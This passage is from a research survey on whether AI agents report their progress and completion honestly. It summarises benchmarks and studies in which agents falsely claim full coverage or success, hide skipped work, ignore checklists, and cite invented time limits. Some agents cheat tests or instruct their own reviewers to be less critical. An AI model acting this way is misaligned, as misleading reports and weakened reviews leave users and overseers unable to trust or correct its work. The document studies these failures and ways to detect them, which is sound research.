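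Under a third arrangement, the harness ignored the agent's reports, read the state of the task and told the agent to continue while work remained. Agents completed 81.1% of the tasks when the message also allowed them to use default values for missing details, as the simulated user's messages did under the other two arrangements. Without that permission, they completed 40.8%. The higher figure is encouraging for harnesses that check the work directly, but this arrangement also changed who spoke to the agent and how, so it is unclear how much the checking itself contributed.

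### Progress on a job with no finish line

All the tasks so far have a definite end, but many real jobs don't, such as making a program faster or getting more people to sign up for a service. On these jobs, an agent can only say whether the latest change made things better. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how reliable such claims are.

They asked an agent to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. The visitors were simulated, and their decisions depended on four features of the site: whether the page had a clear sign-up prompt, how large it was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The program that counted sign-ups ran on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach. In each run, the agent made six changes, one after another, and said what each was meant to achieve.

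The agent claimed an improvement all 54 times, but signups stayed the same or fell 56% of the time. In one run, the agent's first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added social proof above the sign-up button, an email field and a customer's testimonial. All three are commonly recommended for websites, but each one reduced signups, which ended at 91.

An agent that has just edited a page in order to increase signups will naturally say that the edit should increase signups. Its claim is a prediction, and it had no way to observe the result before making it. The more useful part of the experiment compares three ways of deciding whether to keep a change:

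| Basis for keeping a change | Kept changes that brought no gain | Final signups (average) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model's judgement of the edited site | 44% | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 0%, by design | 113.0 |

The stronger model had the full text of the site, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, along with instructions to reject changes that lacked good evidence. It still kept 40% of the harmful changes and rejected 38% of the helpful ones. For comparison, Park and Choi ran a second task with five visible requirements, such as a form with an email field and a length of 40 to 80 words. The same model made no mistakes on that task, so it could judge progress well when the evidence was visible.

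The agent's own claims did no better on the visible task, where half of the changes kept because of them added nothing. But the software accepted any edit that came with a reason, and nobody asked the agent to check its work against the five requirements. The experiment therefore shows that a harness shouldn't accept unprompted claims of improvement. It doesn't show whether the agent could have answered a specific question better.

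This was a pilot with one agent model and three runs per condition, and the size of the effects depends on how the researchers programmed the visitors. In one case, the simulator rewarded the agent for removing email verification, which a real business might regret. Still, it seems right that neither closer questioning nor training on past examples can replace a measurement when the agent has no access to the evidence of its progress.

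### Estimates of how long the work takes

Users also want to know when a job will be finished. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, four models estimated how long they would take on 68 short tasks, such as summarising a document or fixing a small bug, and then did them. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. The study's headline result, that estimates were 4 to 7 times too high, applies only to these two OpenAI models. The two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically guessed too low, and their guesses had no significant relationship to the actual times.

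GPT-5's estimates tended to be higher for tasks that took longer (a correlation of 0.55), but the study suggests that they were based on how hard a task sounded. In 11 pairs of tasks where the one labelled harder ran faster, GPT-5 picked the slower task only twice. Eleven pairs is a small sample, and in some the two times differed by less than a second, so the finding needs repeating.

The study also included six longer jobs that required tools, such as building a landing page or a set of tests. GPT-5 finished each in under 80 seconds, but its forecasts were 6 to 10 times the actual time for five of them and 26 times for the sixth. GPT-4o's errors were less regular. Four of its jobs ran for about ten minutes, and its forecasts for those were within a factor of three. When asked afterwards how long those jobs had taken, it gave at most 5% of the true time. Its forecasts may have been close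 only because it tends to forecast times in minutes and these jobs took minutes.

These models are now old, and they had no clock. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer agents that could look up the time with a tool, but the agents' forecasts were still mostly too high. When the researchers removed information about time from the record of a run, the typical error in the agents' estimates after the run grew fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Claude Fable 5.1. The increase came mostly from short questions that the agents had stretched to fill the requested time. These agents appear to work out how long they have been running by reading timestamps.

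Elapsed time is still a poor guide to progress, because agents treat time so differently. When users asked for 16 times as much work time on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable about twice as long. Fable mostly stopped when it considered the task finished, however much time users had asked for. Half an hour into a one-hour job, Astra has probably used half of its time but has not necessarily done half of the work, while Fable may be about to stop or may have stopped already.

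Telling a model about its past errors might improve its forecasts. GPT-5's average overestimate fell from a factor of 13.2 to 2.3 after it was told that it had overestimated one task by a factor of 4.2. But the tasks before and after the feedback were different, which could explain some or all of the improvement. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* recommends that developers instead record how long each type of task takes and look the figure up. A harness with a list of the remaining parts could then add up their recorded times without asking the agent for a forecast.

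## Comparing the final report with the work that was done

Researchers can test an agent's final report against the record of the run or the state of the environment. Smyth and colleagues used the record in their benchmark, OverclaimBench, which gives an agent a folder of files to review and then checks whether the agent honestly reports how many it looked at.

### Five file reviews

Each of the five scenarios asks for a brief based on many files. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files so they could also measure what an incomplete review missed.

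| Scenario | What the brief should cover | Files counted | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | The main risks in a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | What to fix first in a cloud configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Release check | Whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Proof review | Whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready to sign off | 240 | 3 |
| Sprint planning | Which tasks a software team should do next | 519 | 3 |

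Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models worked in their developers' command-line tools, and the four open-weight models worked in Claude Code. The prompts did not pressure the agent to exaggerate, and they included a request to explain how it had scoped its review. The files in each scenario fit within every proprietary model's context window, so those agents had room to read everything.

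A program counted a file as touched if a tool call returned at least one line to the agent that appeared in no other file. Reading by subagents, to which the main agent can delegate work, also counted. This rule is lenient, because an agent that saw one such line of a long file got credit for the whole file.

For runs that left files untouched, a model judge (Claude Opus 4.8) used the final report and the list of untouched files to classify whether the agent had disclosed the gap, left it undisclosed or claimed to have read everything. An agent that said it had searched some files instead of reading them counted as disclosing the gap. The judge assessed each of these runs eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91% of them. Most disagreements were over whether the agent had left the gap undisclosed or claimed to have read everything, both of which count as misleading. The repeated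 assessments show that the judge is consistent, but they can't show whether people would agree with it.

### Most incomplete reviews looked complete

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). Skipping files may sometimes have been reasonable, since a person could plan a sprint without opening all 519 documents, but the user still needs to know about it. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. Agents claimed full coverage in 409 of them and didn't mention the gap in another 213. They disclosed it in only 152.

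| Model | Touched every file | Overclaim, if incomplete | Undisclosed gap, if incomplete | Misleading in total, if incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 83% |
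| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 96% |

Grok 4.6 would rank first by a wide margin and Opus 5 eighth if only false statements counted, but Opus 5 ranks first and Grok fifth when undisclosed gaps count too. Grok rarely claimed to have read everything, but it usually didn't mention what it had skipped.

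A user can't tell which runs are incomplete, so she needs to know how often a claim of full coverage is false. In 409 runs, the agent made this claim falsely. Only 366 runs touched every file, so at most 366 claims could have been true. At least 53% of the claims were therefore false.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Across the benchmark, agents claimed full coverage about as often in runs where they had read less than a tenth of the material as in runs where they had read nearly all of it, so readers can't tell much from the claim about how much was left unread.

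A final report can fail to disclose a gap in the work even when every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. That was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of them, because compiling a file doesn't require reading it.

The best admissions were specific enough to act on. In one proof review, Opus 5 reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, listed how many of those came from each folder, and identified 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap.

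A stricter definition of reading would have produced worse results. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read fewer than half of the lines. GPT-5.6 Sol reported reading all 240 proofs in a run where it had received only 57% of the lines, and the benchmark still counted that run as complete.

### Defects that the reviews missed

Before testing any agents, the researchers recorded which lines a reader would need to see in order to identify each planted defect. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all of those lines had reached them, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. The share of defects missed varied with the kind of report:

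| Kind of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Left the gap undisclosed | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed full coverage | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 76.8% |

The last figure pools five very different scenarios, so it does not show that honest agents did the worst work. Agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review, where the defects were wrong steps in three proofs and were generally harder to spot. The runs that admitted gaps therefore faced more of the hardest defects. Testing whether honest runs missed more would require comparing them with misleading runs of the same scenario.

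The comparison between 58.2% and 32.4% has the same problem, because the two groups contain different mixes of models and scenarios. The higher figure still matters to users, because an agent that claims full coverage gives them a reason to stop looking, while one that reports a gap has at least warned them to look further.

An agent can open a file and still miss what is wrong with it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one of the defective proofs on its own and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly, apparently without noticing the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text.

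### Handing the reading to subagents

An agent with hundreds of files to read can split the work among subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helps by running three Claude and three GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the rest.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
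| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Runs with a misleading report | 276 of 600 | 183 of 600 |
| Runs that admitted a gap | 66 of 600 | 12 of 600 |

Delegation improved the reviews and cut the number of misleading reports by a third. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was even less likely to reveal that. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

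Part of the rise may be due to which runs stayed incomplete. If delegation closed the large gaps and left the small ones, the remaining gaps would be easier to overlook. The main agent may also not know what its subagents skipped. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and known problems.)

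### Tasks chosen to be demanding

These percentages don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour they wanted to measure. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer. Repeating a scenario twenty times shows how much an agent's behaviour varies on it, but the five scenarios cover only a small part of what agents do.

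*BABA-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem with agents that pursue a case on a patient's behalf. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not achieved every required outcome. In 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs, the agent chose to stop early, while only 219 runs reached the limit on actions. Of the runs that agents stopped early, just 3% contained no work.

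### Claims of success checked against a database

An agent may carry out every action it reports and still not achieve what the user wanted. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for cases of "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment shows that it has not.

For τ²-bench, Advani took 9,876 published runs by eight models. The benchmark checks whether the environment ends in the state the task required, and 1,730 runs had failed. Advani used keyword patterns to sort the closing messages of the failed runs. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" counted as claims of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. In a sample of 200 messages, human labels agreed with the patterns in 91.5% of cases.

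By this measure, agents claimed success in 616 of the failed runs (35.6%), admitted failure in 753 and left the matter unclear in 361. They falsely claimed success in about 6% of all runs. The share of failed runs in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers. Advani found that this model often reasoned that its action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

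False successes also varied by kind of task, making up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks. A telecom customer can look at the phone and see that it still doesn't work, which may discourage or expose false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since there was only one such set of tasks and it produced 15 false successes. Wang and colleagues used the same telecom tasks for their stage reports, so premature claims of completion may be more common in other customer-service work than their results suggest.

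The second set of runs came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps for email, payments, shopping and music. The agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani didn't need to interpret any wording. The benchmark's tests checked whether the apps had changed as required. Two of the four agent designs always recorded success when they finished, so Advani left them out. With the other two, agents recorded success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8%. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all several generations old, so this figure is weak evidence about current agents.

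### Why model judges missed false successes

Developers often ask a second model to read the record of a run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on τ²-bench with five different prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at distinguishing false successes from real ones, with an AUROC of 0.64 (guessing gives 0.5) when the agent's closing message was missing and 0.58 when it could read that message. Supplying the benchmark's own task specification produced 0.63, so a lack of information about the goal doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

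Advani attributes this to the judges taking confident wording as evidence. They rated failed runs as more complete when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. In AppWorld, the agents wrote no closing messages, and the judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps. The best AUROC there was 0.54, and Advani suggests that the judges mistook long sequences of activity for success.

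All five judges on τ²-bench are now dated, and newer models may do better. The judge in OverclaimBench also had a much easier job, because it only had to compare the report with a supplied list of the files the agent hadn't touched, while Advani's judges had to determine on their own whether the task was finished.

Simple text classifiers did better than the judges. These classifiers count words and pairs of words, give more weight to distinctive ones, and learn from labelled runs which ones tend to accompany false success. On tasks not in the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on τ²-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld, where the "words" were calls to the apps.

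The AppWorld data contained only failed runs, so the score of 0.95 measures how well a classifier separates false successes from admitted failures. Only the τ²-bench score of 0.83 measures how well a classifier can tell whether a claimed success is real, which is more useful to a user.

The τ²-bench classifier does not appear to have simply relearned Advani's keywords, even though the classifier and the keyword labels both draw on the same closing messages. On randomly divided runs, a version that was not given the closing message scored 0.92, and a version given only the closing message scored 0.93.

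A bigger concern is that the classifiers had learned from labelled runs of the same benchmark, while the judges had no such examples. When Advani trained a classifier on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, not far above the best judge's. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, it recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. Confident wording can also mislead both classifiers and judges. Rewriting admissions of failure in the style of a success changed roughly 20–25% of their verdicts. Advani recommends using the classifiers to choose which runs people should check, and checking the environment directly where the stakes are high.

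### Search agents that stop too soon

When an agent answers a research question, the unfinished part may be a condition it never checked. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, collected 215 questions whose answers had to satisfy at least three conditions. A model followed each agent's search step by step and recorded whether the search results supported each condition and whether the agent seemed to believe it held.

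In one example, an agent answers "Drake" to a question whose answer must meet four conditions. It has evidence for the first but asserts the second without any. It overlooks search results that contradict the third, and it never checks the fourth. Agents could also get stuck repeating searches that produced nothing new, until they gave up and answered anyway.

Without outside help, the agents gave answers with at least one unsupported condition on 52% to 95% of the questions. The most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, but it reached about a third of those correct answers (19.1% of all questions) without finding support for every condition. Using a larger model didn't necessarily lead to more checking. When one agent was switched from a 20-billion-parameter model to a 120-billion-parameter one, its accuracy rose from 36.3% to 39.1%, but its rate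 of answers with an unsupported condition also rose, from 62.8% to 76.3%.

Ko and colleagues then showed the agents an up-to-date list of which conditions had support. For the agent with the larger model, underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8% and accuracy rose to 50.7%. Forcing it to keep searching reduced underverified answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy only to 41.3%. The list seems to have helped the agent drop bad candidates as well as check good ones. However, the same model maintained the list and scored the answers for support, so some of the fall in underverified answers may come from using the same model's judgement twice. The accuracy figures are more reliable because a different model scored them. For Tongyi DeepResearch, the list made little difference, and underverified answers fell only from 52.1% to 51.4%.

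Newer models can also stop too soon. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on websites designed to steer them towards certain products. In its hardest tasks, the best product was deep in 88 pages of results. In all 50 of its failures, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first page and bought something that met the requirements but wasn't the best choice. Agents often said they had searched enough in both successful and failed runs, so a user couldn't have relied on that statement to tell which runs had succeeded.

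### Finishing without reporting it

Agents can also complete a task and not report it. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, studied this with 20 models that controlled a simulated robot in a house. The agent saw only the robot's camera view, got no signal that an action had worked, and had to end each attempt by reporting the state of the task. The researchers scored whether the agent reached the goal and, separately, whether it both reached the goal and reported it correctly.

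Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of attempts, but Doubao correctly reported success in 37.1% of attempts and InternVL in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 attempts in which InternVL reached the goal, it ran out of steps without reporting anything, and it mostly moved around after reaching the goal. When models correctly reported success, they usually did so within two steps of reaching the goal.

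Other models reported success too readily. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, falsely reported success at the end of 69.9% of its attempts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 54.0%. Across the ten models that the researchers analysed most closely, 65–88% of false claims of success came after the agent had made no measurable progress. In these cases, the agent may have misread the scene or used the report to end the attempt.

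Chen and colleagues also tried telling the agent when its path was blocked or an object was out of reach. Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but attempts without any report rose by 8.5 points, and correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9. The extra information made the model less likely to claim success but barely improved its ability to recognise it, so measuring only false claims would have overstated the improvement.

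These agents had much less information than a coding agent, which can run tests and read error messages. More recent models may also be better at ending a run properly. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents control a robot by writing code, GPT-6 Astra ended 72 of 75 attempts by calling "done", compared with 63 and 54 for Claude Opus in two setups. Astra was also more often right about whether it had succeeded, including after failed attempts.

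### False reports in everyday coding

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents from September 2024 to April 2026. A model searched the sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. It found 16,118, and two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

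Agents reported inaccurately on their own work in 22.6% of those episodes. That figure is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of the sessions contained an inaccurate report that the search detected. The category is also broader than overclaiming in OverclaimBench, because it includes cases where an agent wrote a feature and reported that it worked, but the developer found that it didn't.

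However, the study's count can't include false reports that nobody noticed or that a developer fixed without comment. The unnoticed ones are the most likely to cause trouble later. Among visibly resolved episodes of all kinds, 91% required the developer to object first, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3%.

The share of episodes that involved inaccurate reports grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per developer message fell, so inaccurate reports may not have become more frequent. Some of the growth may also have come from developers using command-line sessions more, since inaccurate reports made up 26.7% of episodes there and 20.4% in code editors. Within each type of session, the upward trend was not statistically significant.

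Model developers and evaluators now look for this behaviour too. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaimed success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. They also say that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documents agents that invented accomplishments or presented them misleadingly.

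After its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI tried to correct the problem by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models were released after that work, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench ended in a misleading report. The benchmark didn't test versions of those models without the training, so the training may still have helped.

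## Finding out whether the agent knows what it has left unfinished

An agent that reports unfinished work as complete may be unable to detect what is missing, or it may be able to detect it but not report it. The user sees the same false report in both cases, but a fix for one may not work for the other.

If the agent can't tell what it has left unfinished, something else has to check the work. In an example from *StructAgent* (2026), an agent had to fill 21 cells with the host cities of three conferences from 2013 to 2019, and it claimed to be done after filling 8. A separate auditor rechecked the cells, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 were filled. Rewarding this agent for honesty would not have helped it find the empty cells, and at best would have taught it to sound less sure about everything.

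If the agent can tell what it has left unfinished, the developer only has to get that information into the agent's report, either by asking for it or by changing what training rewards.

Some false reports look like honest mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was meant to update hadn't changed. Another agent announced that all tasks were complete after two tests passed, but its code skipped part of the job in a case the tests didn't cover. Both agents seem to have concluded from too little evidence that they were finished, and they might well have said yes if someone had asked.

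An agent's behaviour often doesn't show whether it knows that its task is unfinished. When robot-controlling agents claimed success after making no progress, Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had misjudged their progress or habitually ended attempts by claiming success. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) uses a method that could help distinguish these explanations. It asks a model several questions about the same recorded state, including which subgoals are complete and what to do next. The model answers each question from the state alone, so no answer can influence another. If the model correctly lists a subgoal as unfinished but chooses to stop when asked for its next action, it can work out what is missing and doesn't act on it.

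### Can a model tell whether the work succeeded?

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models can judge work like their own. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which the average repair changes 107 lines across four files, and had agents built on three models attempt them. Separate agents, each using the same model as the one doing the work, then estimated the chance of success. Some saw only the task and the existing code. Others read the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps in the run, and others reviewed the finished patch. All of them could explore the code, but not change it or see the test results.

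The table gives the average forecast, with the AUROC in brackets:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repairs that succeeded** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| At 25% of steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| At 50% of steps | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| At 75% of steps | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
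| Finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Finished patch, told to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Agents that reviewed finished patches overestimated the success rate by 34 to 55 percentage points. Across all the methods, agents predicted at least a 70% chance of success in 62% of their forecasts for failed repairs, but less than a 30% chance in only 11% of their forecasts for successful ones.

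OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, but broken tasks don't fully explain the reviewers' overestimates. Even if 30 of these 100 tasks had faulty tests, and all 30 rejected a working repair, the true success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%, which are still below what the reviewers predicted.

The evidence that the agents couldn't tell good patches from bad ones is weaker. The 95% confidence intervals for the AUROC of the finished-patch reviews are wide (0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude) because there were only 100 tasks and few successes. Faulty tests would also push the measured AUROC towards 0.5, because they label some good patches as failures. The agents may therefore have had a modest ability to tell the patches apart that this study was too small to detect.

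Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed as in runs that failed. Claude's dropped by an average of 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones, so stopping the runs with the largest drops would have tended to stop the wrong ones. Claude's average confidence then rose from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61% for the finished patch. Perhaps the agents mostly judged by appearances, since a run that is still going looks unfinished and a patch looks like a solution.

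In one task, an agent that had seen only the request gave the repair a 45% chance of working, because it wasn't sure which setting the browser software would need. A second agent saw a plausible patch and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a coherent solution can draw attention away from what makes a task hard.

### Judging the task or judging the run

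For all three models, the forecasts made before any work began had a slightly higher AUROC than the reviews of finished patches, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Agents that hadn't seen any work can only have been judging how hard the task was, and the later estimates may also have relied on difficulty.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using two software repairs that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one of them nine times and the other once. A forecaster that ignored the runs and gave each one its task's success rate would score an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within either task it would score 0.5, because every attempt would get the same forecast. It could help someone decide which tasks to give to an agent, but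 not which attempt to check. The 100 tasks in the February study were all different, so its AUROC values can't separate the ability to tell harder tasks from easier ones from the ability to tell failed attempts from successful ones at the same task.

Placing checkpoints at percentages of a run is also a problem because nobody knows how long a run will be until it ends. A long first quarter means the whole run is very long, which can hint at the outcome. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure predictor, it scored 0.63 at 25% of the run but only 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the work. Agents in the February study may have had the same unfair advantage at their checkpoints, yet most did little better than guessing.

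The forecasting agents were also fresh instances with no memory of doing the work. An agent that had just written the patch might do better because it remembers which attempts failed, or worse because its own earlier claims are still in its context. Kaddour and colleagues ran a small comparison on 25 tasks to see whether models favour their own work. Both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, and forecasts were too high in every pairing.

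Newer agents may be better judges of their own work. In the robot tasks of *CodeActionBench*, agents judged their own attempts. GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 34.2% in one setup and 26.8% in another. The other failed attempts weren't all judged correctly, because some ended without any claim when the agent ran out of budget.

### What asking for bugs changes

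Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered every model's average forecast, but the lower forecasts weren't necessarily better informed. Like the recalibration described earlier, subtracting the same number of points from every forecast can correct a uniform bias but doesn't change how the patches rank. Someone could make that correction knowing only how often the agent usually succeeds, but would need evidence about the individual patches to improve the ranking.

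For GPT, asking for bugs had much the same effect as that subtraction, lowering forecasts by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 on failed ones. Claude's forecasts fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. If asking for bugs helped these two models tell failures from successes, their forecasts would fall more on failures, as they did here, but neither difference was statistically significant.

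One case suggests how such a gain could come about. An ordinary reviewer looked at a plausible one-line change that added a field to a library's search results, and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the code further, found that a later step would drop the new field, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. The second reviewer had gathered evidence that the first hadn't, but reviews that looked for bugs also cost more, averaging $0.52 per task compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

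### Agents that admit the gap when asked

In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that agents that had claimed to be finished usually admitted, as soon as he asked, that they weren't. This suggests that they could tell what was missing.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch to other jobs while it waits, and to make the program interruptible. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't make the program interruptible or do any testing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had really done the conversion, it said it hadn't. He then told it to remove the old versions, and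 it again did only part of the job without mentioning the rest.

Another agent ran a script to set up new machines, saw errors showing that the script had failed, and reported only that the task was done. When he later asked about the machines, it knew about the failure. A third agent built a set of test questions that contained part of their answers. It presented a neatly formatted sample without comment, but spotted the flaw immediately when he asked whether it noticed any issues.

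*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a similar contrast on coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. Models that had cheated disclosed it in all 55 reports they were asked to write. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 disclosed it unprompted in none of 52 cases, though in most of those they wrote no visible text.

Direct questions don't always work, since the agents that Wang and colleagues questioned after false claims of completion simply repeated them.

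### Checklists, exit conditions and reviewers

Greenblatt also tried, without retraining the model, to make agents finish their work. Instructions to be thorough and not stop early had little effect because Opus 4.5 often ignored them. A checklist to complete before exiting helped somewhat, and it helped more when it included a review by a second agent. But the first agent would answer the reviewer's objections by citing time limits that didn't exist, or by recording the missing work as a known limitation instead of doing it.

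He then had the software stop the agent from exiting until it wrote a specific statement that it had completed the task and the whole checklist. Agents sometimes wrote the statement when it was false. Others fixed a few problems and skipped the remaining steps, so he required them to start the checklist again after each fix. Giving agents a budget also backfired, because they used it as an excuse to stop.

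Putting an outside agent in charge also helped. This agent divided the job into smaller tasks, reviewed each result and created a new task for anything missing, often assigning it to a worker with an empty context window. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the agent spent too long on it, so he used a shorter one and added separate checks.

Persuasive write-ups sometimes misled the reviewers, who were also more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what kind to look for. When an agent launched its own reviewer, it sometimes gave it instructions that made the review less critical. Greenblatt also suspects that reviews become less reliable when a system uses them repeatedly to direct its own work, because it learns to satisfy the reviewer. He estimates that measures he tailored to the worst cases solved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and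 about 50% of another.

His account has limits, most of which he points out himself. He used Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually large or hard-to-check jobs, often with no human involved for long periods. He expects much less trouble in ordinary programming where a person follows along. He didn't count how often agents admitted gaps, or ask the same questions about finished work for comparison.

He also expects the problem to shrink. He gave it about a 70% chance of being greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance of virtually disappearing, on tasks as hard for future models as his were for these. He is more confident that agents will stop quitting early than that they will stop overselling their work, and he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist where even experts struggle to check the result. OverclaimBench has since found that newer Claude models gave misleading reports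 on most of the reviews they left incomplete, but its tasks are too different from his to test the forecast.

### What an admission proves

An agent that admits a gap as soon as it is asked may not have known about the gap when it wrote its report. While writing the report, it was summarising what it had done. A question such as "Did you complete the full instructions?" gives it a reason to compare the instructions with the record of its work, possibly for the first time. If that record is still in its context, it can find the gap then.

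Asking an agent whether it has finished a job may also hint that it hasn't, since people seldom ask when they are sure the job is done. Greenblatt noticed that agents sometimes took a request to look for issues as a sign that an issue existed, and one agent kept asking him where the issue was when there was none. An agent that says "not quite" whenever someone questions its work would appear honest if researchers asked only about unfinished jobs, even though it would be wrong about every finished one. Researchers can check for this by asking the same question after runs in which the agent finished the job, and by asking for a list of the missing parts, which is harder to guess.

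They could also give the record of the run to a fresh instance of the same model. If the fresh instance finds the gap just as easily, the first agent's answer might not have come from anything it knew earlier. An agent's account of its own motives is no better evidence. When Greenblatt challenged Opus 4.5 about its invented time limits, the model agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He doubts that he learned much more from this than he would have from another model's reading of the transcript.

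Whether the agent already knew about a gap or found it only when asked matters little to someone who just wants to know what is missing, because a correct answer is useful either way. The difference matters more to a developer. If the agent finds the gap only when prompted, the solution may be to add a checking step before the report. If it had already found the gap, the developer needs to change whatever keeps it from reporting the gap.

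### How training could produce false reports

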